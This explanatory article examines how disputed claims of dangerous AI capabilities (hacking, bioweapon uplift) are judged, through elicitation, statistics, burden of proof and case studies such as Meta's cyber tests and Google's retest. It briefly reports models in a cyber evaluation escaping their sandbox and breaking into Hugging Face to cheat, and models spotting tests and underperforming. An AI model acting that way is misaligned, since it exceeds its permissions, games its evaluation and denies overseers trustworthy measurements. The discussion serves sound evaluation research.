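# Adjudicating contested claims that an AI model has dangerous capabilities

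## What is in dispute when a capability claim is contested

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is a model's ability to cause serious harm or substantially help someone cause it. Two common examples are breaking into computer networks and guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Developers, the companies that train the models, test for such abilities before release and publish results. Many also have a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds and the stronger safeguards that apply when a model reaches one. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence. Rival companies also run their own tests, as do non-profits such as METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards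 and Innovation (CAISI).

Evaluators often disagree. One reports that a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Another tests the same model and either fails to reproduce the result or reproduces it and sees no cause for concern. Such disputes usually involve several questions, not just whether the model can do the task.

### Five claims in one sentence

Take a developer's announcement that its model can break into a company's network. Someone who hears it might take it to mean any of the following:

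1. The model got into a test network once.
2. It gets in reliably, on most attempts.
3. It gets in under realistic conditions, with defenders at work and nobody supplying hints.
4. It gives an attacker something that the tools already available do not. The usual word for this difference is uplift.
5. The result is dangerous enough that somebody has to act on it, by adding safeguards or holding the model back.

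Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably. They gave each model twenty attempts at each of 507 harmless office tasks, such as refunds, changed bookings and insurance claims. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and all twenty times on 11%. Claude Opus 5 fell less steeply, from 66.5% on a single attempt to 47.5% on all twenty. One could cite the same Qwen results to show that the model can do about nine-tenths of the tasks, or that an employer could depend on it for about a tenth.

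Which figure matters for danger depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the person using the model. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own machine can discard failed attempts and needs only one success. An intruder whose first clumsy attempt sets off an alarm needs the model to succeed more reliably.

An unrealistic test can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmark tasks tend to resemble the tasks on which developers train their models, so scores may overstate what a model can do elsewhere. But refusals, CAPTCHAs and broken infrastructure can also make a model fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question, and a determined user would work around these obstacles. If the evaluator works around them too, the parties then dispute how much of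 the success is due to the evaluator.

Carter Musheno explains uplift using a ladder and a gate in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). The gate is the point at which some harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials and access they already have. A model may add rungs, but explaining uranium enrichment to someone doesn't give them centrifuges. The same model, with the same scores, can therefore matter a great deal to a well-equipped laboratory and hardly at all to a novice. Two experts with different attackers in mind will disagree without either being wrong about the model.

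A claim that a result demands action requires a threshold as well as a measurement, and developers have often not set one. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) criticized OpenAI for clearing its models partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 70% on those puzzles, but the company had not said what score would count as dangerous. Without a stated threshold, further testing cannot settle whether such a score demands action.

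### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model's performance depends heavily on how it is tested. Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. The harness is the software that supplies the tools, memory and retries. Under-elicitation means doing too little elicitation, so that the model scores below what it can do.

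The choice of elicitation method can change a score greatly. Stein-Perlman recounts that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. A retest by Google researchers raised the score on one set of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100%. METR found that on some tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than moving from one model version to another. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which cites METR's finding, concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

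A success is stronger evidence about a capability than a failure is, because of what a capability claim means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". That is a claim about what would happen under suitable conditions. A real success shows that such conditions exist, though not yet that the system would succeed reliably. A failure covers only the prompts, tools and attempts that the evaluator used, and the next evaluator may have better ones. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore concludes that a developer's own evaluation gives a lower bound on what its model can do and never an upper one.

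Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a numerical example of why one success can be stronger evidence than many failures. If a testing procedure produces a false success one time in a hundred, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by a hundred. A string of failures barely changes the odds between a model that succeeds very rarely and one that could not succeed under any procedure, because the first would probably have failed every time too.

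A model's success on an evaluation is evidence of the tested capability only if the success is real. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Musheno treats the episode as a warning about containment. It also shows why a score and the behavior behind it have to be judged separately. A score that rests on stolen answers is worthless as a measure of the set task, but the intrusion itself demonstrated hacking ability that could not be explained by an easy test.

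Kaur argues that critics of safety testing go too far when they dismiss tests that find no harm. The question is often how frequently a model does something harmful, and a clean record helps answer it. If the choice is between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, 520 harmless responses in a row are stronger evidence than one harmful response among 520, by a factor of about 1.4. Below a rate of roughly one in 750, the one harmful response is the stronger evidence, so the critics are right about rare and catastrophic behaviour.

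Evaluators cannot try everything, so they need a standard for how much elicitation is enough. A sensible standard, which at least one developer has written into its framework, is that the effort should match the resources of the attackers the developer is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that passage a score of 75% and asked what resources the developer had in mind.

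### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The usual measure of whether a model can do something at all is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Whether a model "can do the task" depends on how many attempts the speaker has in mind. A model that succeeds 2% of the time looks harmless on one attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once is about 18% in ten attempts (1 − 0.98^10) and about 87% in a hundred.

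The same formula limits what an evaluator may conclude from failure. If a model fails all twenty trials, the highest true success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the rate p at which twenty straight failures would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives p of about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close approximation, here 15%. A model with a 14% success rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 78% of the time, so an evaluator who sees only failures may be testing a model that would usually work for an attacker who can try ten times. The 2% model would fail all twenty trials about two times in three. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 299 straight failures.

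Those limits account only for bad luck. If the harness lacks a tool the model needs, every attempt fails for the same reason, and the evaluator learns nothing by running more. Average scores can also be ambiguous. A score of 2% over fifty tasks might mean that the model has a 2% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves one and never solves the rest. In the second case, allowing a hundred attempts at each task would not raise the score.

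Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass@k gives estimates that are too low on average. Their estimator instead calculates the share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from the n that the evaluator ran, that contain at least one success. If one of twenty attempts succeeds, half of all possible groups of ten include that attempt, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50%. Putting the 5% success rate into the formula gives 40%.

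Anthropic once used pass@10 partly because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that passes a task 10% of the time until it passes far more often. That may well be right, but it is an assumption about training and does not follow from the measure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) says the measure "neither predicts nor bounds" performance after further training. Even a pass@100 of zero therefore does not rule out high performance after fine-tuning.

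Published results often leave out what a reader needs for any of these calculations. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that many papers on AI agents report only the single-attempt score, too often from one run. A bare "0%" is especially hard to interpret because it can come from very different tests or be a small number rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared several developers' reported zeros and near-zeros and found that OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's from a set of tasks with thirty attempts at each, and Google's from a set of tasks with five to thirty attempts at each, depending on difficulty.

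### The experimenter's regress

Two evaluators can test the same model with different harnesses and get opposite answers about whether it has a dangerous capability. Deciding which test was better can require already knowing whether the model has the capability, which is what the tests were meant to establish.

The sociologist Harry Collins described the problem in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, using the case of physicist Joseph Weber. Weber suspended a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. In 1969 he claimed to be detecting gravitational waves, at about seven peaks a day, far more than cosmological theory seemed to allow. Six other experiments looked for the waves and did not find them. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber found fault with all six experiments, and other critics of Weber found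 fault with five of them.

Collins called the difficulty the experimenter's regress. To learn whether such waves were reaching the Earth, physicists needed a detector that gave the correct result, but they did not know what the correct result was. Weber later suggested that his bar might be working in a more sensitive mode than anyone had assumed, which would explain the high count. Nautilus' *Gravity waves and neutrinos* describes this argument, which comes close to judging the instrument by its reading. When Collins interviewed physicists about whom they believed, their reasons included the experimenter's personality, nationality and university's prestige.

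Disputes about elicitation can easily become circular, with critics judging a test by whether it gave the result they expected. When an evaluator reports that a model failed, a critic may answer that the harness must have been poor, because a good one would have brought the ability out. When another evaluator reports a success, a different critic may answer that the task must have been too easy or the answer must have leaked, because models of this kind can't do such things. Either critic may be right, but if the only evidence against the test is its result, the other side has no reason to change its mind.

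One way to resolve this is to calibrate the instrument by trying it on a case where the answer is known. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found that they could detect the pulses but Weber's method of analysis could not. The equivalent for an AI test is to run the harness on tasks the model is known to solve. If the model fails those too, its failure on the contested task is not evidence that it lacks the capability.

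Roughly this kind of check has already been done. METR had measured a score of 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic tested the same model on the same subset and got 0.21, then reported 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Even so, an evaluator whose set-up gets less than half the score others have already reached with the same model has weak grounds for saying what the newer model cannot do.

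The procedure must also be tested on models or tasks where success should be impossible, because a high success rate when the danger is present doesn't show that the procedure can detect its absence. In Kaur's arithmetic, if a procedure succeeds 90% of the time when the danger is present and 10% of the time when it is absent, a single failure shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If it succeeds 90% of the time in both cases, neither success nor failure is evidence of whether the danger is present.

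Collins did not think calibration could break the circle by itself, because it works only if everyone accepts that the artificial signal resembles the real one. He maintains that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept this. Allan Franklin, who has argued with Collins about the case for decades, replies that physicists had good reasons for their verdict. They had shared data and tried Weber's preferred analysis on it. They also knew of a programming error that had produced spurious coincidences, and of a coincidence Weber had reported between recordings made four hours apart. This account comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, so it is one side's version. But Collins denies ever having called Weber's critics irrational, and he and Franklin disagree less than their long argument suggests. Calibration replaces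 a question nobody can answer with a narrower one, whether the stand-in is close enough to the real thing, and people can usually make progress on that.

Stand-in tasks for AI models have a weakness that aluminium bars do not, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. A model might solve every harmless calibration task and still underperform on the hazardous one, while the harness appeared to be working properly.

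In some fields the circle hardly arises. Collins's own example was a type of laser that is hard to build but can vaporise concrete once it works, so nobody disputes whether a given one is working. A program that takes control of a fully patched computer is similar. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is harder to settle, because no responsible evaluator will carry the test through to the end, and the parties can only argue about proxies.

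### Burden and standard of proof

Somebody has to decide whether to release the model even when the evidence doesn't settle whether it has the dangerous capability. The burden of proof determines which side loses in that case. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a finding.

Developers have placed the burden of proof sometimes on the claim that a model is dangerous and sometimes on the claim that it is not. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons, so doubt counted against the model. The same year, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous capabilities in this area because it did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the key steps. This standard gave the model the benefit of the doubt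 and, by including "consistently", also required the help to be reliable before it counted as dangerous. A model that helps occasionally would need extra safeguards under the first standard but would be cleared under the second.

Who should bear the burden of proof depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, M the loss from missing it, and F the loss from a false alarm. Acting on the claim has the lower expected loss when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, or equivalently when q is greater than F / (F + M). If the two losses are equal, one should act when the danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, any chance above 1% is enough. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about safeguards because they weigh the mistakes differently, and more testing won't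 settle that disagreement.

The harms of a false alarm and of a missed danger are both hard to estimate. A false alarm can keep a useful tool from the people who defend networks, and acting too early can entrench safeguards that do not work. A missed danger is worst when nobody can withdraw the model, as with open weights, which is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls for developers to finish elicitation before such a release. A less burdensome safeguard lowers F, which makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

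Standards of proof can also rise as the number of tests grows. In the 1960s, particle physicists would accept a new particle on a three-standard-deviation effect, which chance alone produces at a given point in the data 0.27% of the time. They raised the threshold to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%, when someone pointed out that the field plotted so many graphs each year that three-standard-deviation flukes were bound to turn up. AI evaluators have the same problem whenever they allow many attempts. If an automatic grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a model that fails all of its hundred attempts still has about a 63% chance of being credited with at least one success. When a claim rests on a single success in a hundred attempts, someone needs to check that success by hand and, better, reproduce it.

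The parties have stakes in how the dispute is settled. A developer gains from a finding that its model is safe enough to sell, but it can also gain from a reputation for building alarmingly powerful models. *Against credulous AI hype* accuses Anthropic of publishing capability claims without releasing the model in order to build interest before its share listing. Rivals gain if a competitor looks reckless or its claims look inflated. Governments want warning of threats, and may also want to help a national industry or discredit a foreign one. Independent evaluators depend on access, funding and attention. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that David Sacks, as Donald Trump's AI czar, dismissed one piece of work on deceptive behaviour in models as "effectively designed to grab headlines". These motives do not show that a result is wrong, but they are a reason to want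 the details of the test. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

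## Meta's cyber tests and Google's retest, 2024

In April 2024 Meta published a set of security tests for language models and reported that the models did poorly at exploiting software flaws. Two months later, two security researchers at Google ran some of the same tests with a different harness, and the score of one model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 5% to 100%. The model had not improved in the meantime, since it scored 2% when the researchers used Meta's prompt.

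*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) created most of its exploitation tests with software that writes small programs and plants a flaw in each. Since the programs were new, no model could have memorised the answers. The model had to supply an input that exploited the flaw. In the buffer overflow tests, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for its input, and anything longer overwrites a number stored in the adjacent memory. A model earned half marks for changing that number at all and full marks for changing it to a value in the required range.

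Meta tried models from the Llama, CodeLlama and GPT families. Most scored zero on the buffer overflow tests. Meta concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", though it expected them to get better at exploitation as they got better at coding.

### What Google changed

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, Google's team for finding undiscovered software flaws, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. Meta gave the model a source file and required it to produce the winning input immediately, in a fixed format, with no reasoning allowed. Human researchers, by contrast, form a guess, run the program, see what happened and try again.

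Their harness, Project Naptime, let the model do the same. It could reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts for the arithmetic and watch the program in a debugger. Software checked automatically whether an answer worked. Each attempt could run to sixteen steps, and Google reported results for one, ten and twenty attempts. These are its scores on the buffer overflow tests, where 1.00 means full marks on every task:

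| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Tools and room to reason therefore accounted for most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement, and repeated attempts accounted for the rest. Google did not test reasoning without tools, so we can't tell how much each of those two contributed. The score of 0.20 overstates what repetition alone achieved. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo got half marks on about two-fifths of the tasks in twenty attempts and full marks on none, and a model could get half marks by happening on an input of about the right length.

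The weaker models gained much less, apparently because they could not manage the tools. They also did worse because neither team told them in the prompt that the task was to exploit a memory flaw. When Google added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72. Any real attacker would have included that sentence, though it could be called a hint.

The results were less dramatic on a second group of tests, in which the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 before Google gave it any tools, because Google had added software that reliably detects memory errors. With Naptime and twenty attempts, the score reached 0.76. Google then noticed that many of the programs would also crash if the input contained an unexpected character, which took little skill to discover. When Google removed that shortcut, the score fell to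 0.55. On the repaired tests, Naptime clearly helped only when the model had repeated attempts. In a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Naptime and 0.26 with Meta's prompt, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.22 with Naptime and 0.27 with Meta's prompt.

### Whether the two teams measured the same thing

Meta and Google used nearly the same tasks but measured different things. Meta measured what a model could answer on the spot, while Google measured what a model could do with a debugger, a way to check its work and up to twenty tries. Meta's score was fair for its own set-up, and Google's rerun of that set-up produced a similar score. The mistake was to infer from Meta's score whether models might disrupt attack and defence, because that depends on what attackers could do with them, and attackers can use a debugger.

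The retest also did not show that Meta had released a dangerous model, because Google retested only models with a proven ability to use tools, which excluded Llama. The model that rose from 5% to 100% on Meta's tasks was OpenAI's, running in Google's harness.

Google also did not think a score of 100% meant much in practice. Meta had written that models reliably solving its tests would indicate a "significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". GPT-4 Turbo solved one group of them, but Glazunov and Brand still judged that such tools needed substantial progress before they could matter to a security researcher's daily work. Real programs are not labeled as containing a flaw, and much of the job is deciding where to look. So Meta was probably right about the danger in 2024, but for reasons that its test had not established.

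That judgement is now out of date. *ExploitGym*, a later benchmark, replaces the synthetic programs with 898 cases drawn from real vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel and in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Leading models now succeed in a fair number of cases. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, also describes a marked improvement over eighteen months, but adds that models still needed people to set their objectives and correct their errors. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 went well beyond anything Meta or Google tested in 2024.

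### The recalculated AI research score

Google DeepMind found a similar problem in its own results in 2025. It had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, where a score of 0 matches a poor starting solution and 1 matches a good human one. The first published score was about 0.15. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (version dated 9 May 2025) gives the score as 0.73 (0.72 in some accounts) and notes that Google had recalculated it using METR's methodology.

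METR's method gives the model a total time budget that can be divided into separate runs, and generally counts the best run. In later tests Google DeepMind allowed 32 hours, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. On one task the model could not see its own score as it worked, so Google DeepMind used the average instead. This was sensible, because the best run is useful only if someone can tell which one it is.

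Google corrected the table and the chart but not the argument. In the card's text, it still put the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, and still cited the model's "poor median performance" as the reason to think it could not greatly speed up AI research. That range may be accurate for a typical run, and 0.73 for the best run. But a laboratory using the model would keep the best run, so 0.73 was the relevant number, and Google did not explain in the card why it was reassuring. Google DeepMind later gave a better reason. It had set its alert threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and self-contained, the kind on which AI should catch up with people early. That may well be right, but the explanation was not in the May card.

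### Stein-Perlman's charge

Both episodes appear in Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). Besides criticizing the missing thresholds, Stein-Perlman argued that developers elicit their models' abilities poorly and publish too little for outsiders to tell how poorly.

The charge about disclosure is easier to check. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, without giving a figure. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, but a reader can't tell how well. In a companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that Google DeepMind reported its cyber results without the number of attempts allowed, and that Anthropic ran one high-variance task only four times. By the same account,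 Meta again left out reasoning and tools in its next set of cyber tests, while acknowledging that this was a limitation.

The evidence for the charge of poor elicitation is thinner, as Stein-Perlman admitted. The examples were "cherry-picked" because the public record did not allow a systematic survey. They show that some developers have elicited capabilities badly, but not how common this is.

No one commented under the post on behalf of a developer. One reader agreed about the cyber tests and reported that Claude Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown vulnerabilities for anyone who knew how to ask. Another partly defended the developers' high thresholds, arguing that current tests demand little long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of limited use in real work. Google DeepMind later gave a similar reason for its RE-Bench threshold.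 The argument is reasonable, but a developer relying on it has to include it in the report. Stein-Perlman also mentioned that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed about scoring a software test on single attempts, but admitted being unable to explain that person's argument.

### What a report must contain

Google could rerun Meta's tests because Meta had published the code. When developers keep their tests private, outsiders depend on the report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies and drew up a standard for such reports, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all. The standard covers question sets on chemistry and biology, though its designers think it would extend easily to cyber tests. The Meta case shows why its requirements matter, including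 the many that look like bookkeeping.

- Model version. Meta's results are labelled GPT-4, but a footnote explains that the exploitation tests used GPT-4 Turbo, because GPT-4 did not support the required answer format. Without the footnote, Google might have retested the wrong model. STREAM also asks which safeguards were switched on, since refusals can lower a score.
- Harness and prompts. One added sentence in the prompt nearly tripled a score.
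- Budget of attempts and of tokens, steps or hours. Meta queried each model several times and averaged the results, without giving the number. When Google allowed Gemini 1.5 Pro 32 steps instead of 16 in the crash tests, its score rose from about 0.60 to 0.76.
- Scoring rules. A reader who doesn't know about the half marks will misread the 0.20.
- Human baseline. Neither Meta nor Google tested people, so nobody can tell whether 100% on these tasks is the level of a student or a professional. STREAM asks who the people were, how the evaluator recruited them and how their test differed from the model's.
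- Sample transcripts. Google learned of the missing instruction by reading records of what the models had done, and it published one in full. STREAM asks only for a sample question and answer, which would not have revealed the problem.

STREAM's criteria also cover what score would rule the capability in or out, whether the developer fixed that score before testing, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. Reporting this information would address much of Stein-Perlman's complaint, but a developer could satisfy every criterion by thoroughly describing a bad evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which scores published evaluations for completeness, includes the same warning.

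The US government has begun work on a broader standard. In early 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and took comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI bodies, has also published a best-practice document, but it leaves the design of harnesses and test environments, which accounted for the difference between Google's result and Meta's, to the NIST draft and to guidance from METR.

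*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a stronger measure, making such standards a condition of publication at one of the main AI conferences. The rule would apply to any paper that reports a test of autonomous hacking, self-replication, strategic deception or help with weapons of mass destruction, even if the test found no dangerous capability. This is the right scope, since Meta reported a negative finding that failed to hold up. But a conference can bind only those who submit papers to it, and developers usually publish their model reports themselves.

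### What has to stay secret

Some of this information is dangerous to publish. A full set of questions about weaponising a pathogen, with model answers, would be a partial manual. The harness for a cyber test is a hazard too, because attackers could use it as evaluators do, to get a model's best hacking. Secrecy also has a scientific purpose, because published questions can end up in training data, and later models may have memorised the answers.

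Developers can often publish part of the material. STREAM gives the example of a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see how much detail the question demands, and a note puts its difficulty at the 54th percentile. Meta published the software that generates its tests, so anyone can make new ones. NIST now runs a testing programme that keeps test data hidden from the models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme starts with models that handle images as well as text.

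When even a redacted version would be too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include its statement in the report. The developer then gets the same credit as for publishing them. This seems fair if the statement is specific. A reader learns almost nothing from "We reviewed the evaluation." A useful reviewer would confirm the number of attempts, read the failed transcripts, and run the harness on a task that the model is known to solve. Even then, the public would have to trust the reviewer's opinion and couldn't change the set-up to see what happened, as Google did. The arrangement also depends on the reviewer being independent of the developer.

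### How far model reports comply

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. McCaslin and Righetti had helped to write the standard, but for most tests two people graded separately before the group agreed on a verdict, and the developers had a chance to object. The reports predate STREAM, so they could not have followed it.

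The best-documented test in OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. But no report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would prove its conclusions wrong, which are among the things an outsider most needs to challenge a finding.

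Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outperformed the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used an easier format with a single correct choice. When the test's makers ran both models in their recommended format, where the model must identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

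Reed and colleagues had picked these three reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other developers had published no report for their leading model, or too little to grade. Meta, whose open code had made Google's retest possible, said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber capabilities but did not share the results.

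## Whether AI helps novices towards biological weapons

Google could check Meta's conclusion by rerunning the same tasks with better tools, but researchers who study biological weapons can't run the real task. They have instead scored written answers, attack plans, exams and harmless laboratory work. Much of the apparent swing in their results between 2024 and 2026, from reassuring to alarming and partly back, came from changes in what they measured.

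### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

The first large trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. Participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

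Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. Neither group worked faster or came up with more original methods with GPT-4. None of the differences was statistically significant, so they could be due to chance, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It added that the model might still help experts find information, and that nobody yet knew how large a gain would be dangerous.

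The trial was less informative about novices. The students had a median age of 25 and knew more biology than OpenAI had intended. They also used the ordinary GPT-4, which refuses some dangerous questions, while the experts used a special version that answered them. OpenAI found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The trial therefore can't show whether the students gained less because of their inexperience or because of the model's safeguards.

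### The correction for multiple comparisons

The argument that followed was about statistics. OpenAI had run a separate test for each measure, task and group, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test harder to pass as the number of tests grows. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that difference and made no correction.

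Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the correction for multiple comparisons had hidden the main result. Researchers use this correction to guard against someone trying many comparisons and reporting the one that happens to look impressive. But OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether people did better with the model. Marcus guessed that the mistake was innocent, but thought the data should leave readers "more worried than comforted".

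The correction can change whether a result counts as significant. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model has no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Suppose a model helps nobody, and a researcher tests it on five tasks in each of two groups, for ten tests in total. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. A result with a p-value of 0.02 is then significant if it comes from the only test, but not if it comes from one of ten.

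Lowering the significance threshold makes real effects easier to miss. A test that would detect a certain effect 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 would detect it only about 46% of the time at 0.005.

Combining the tasks can produce a different result. Suppose people with the model do slightly better on all five tasks, each time by one standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Each task alone has a p-value of about 0.16, which is not significant even without a correction. But if the five results are independent, their total is 5 / √5 = 2.24 standard errors above zero, with a p-value of about 0.013. The researcher could truthfully report either no significant effect on any task or a significant effect overall.

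The results in OpenAI's trial were not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If the correlation between any two tasks is 0.3, the total in the example falls to 1.51 standard errors and the p-value rises to 0.066. A group that happened to contain slightly better biologists would tend to come out ahead on every task. Marcus overlooked this when he compared the better results of experts with GPT-4 on all five tasks to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. Marcus also pointed out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, against one of 25 without it. With five high scorers in all, chance would put at least four in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

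Marcus was right on his main point, that the correction for multiple comparisons didn't suit OpenAI's headline question of whether the model helped at all. The correction suits someone who wants to know at which stage the model helps. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that standard methods guard against false positives, while in a warning system a false negative may be far more harmful. But choosing total accuracy as the measure after seeing the data can also bias the result. Marcus's proposal to use a larger group of experts and a single test chosen in advance was better than any reanalysis.

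Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raised a scoring problem that no choice of threshold would fix. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew nearly everything could score like someone who knew nothing. Walsh also worried about the conflict of interest when companies test their own models. But outside researchers may not be able to get versions like the one that answered the experts' dangerous questions.

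### RAND's two answers

RAND, an American research organisation, published its own experiment the same month. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked twelve teams of three to plan attacks in four fictional scenarios. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security rated the plans on a nine-point scale.

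Plans for a biological attack scored an average of 3.30 when made with a model and 3.52 when made without one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to work. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities.

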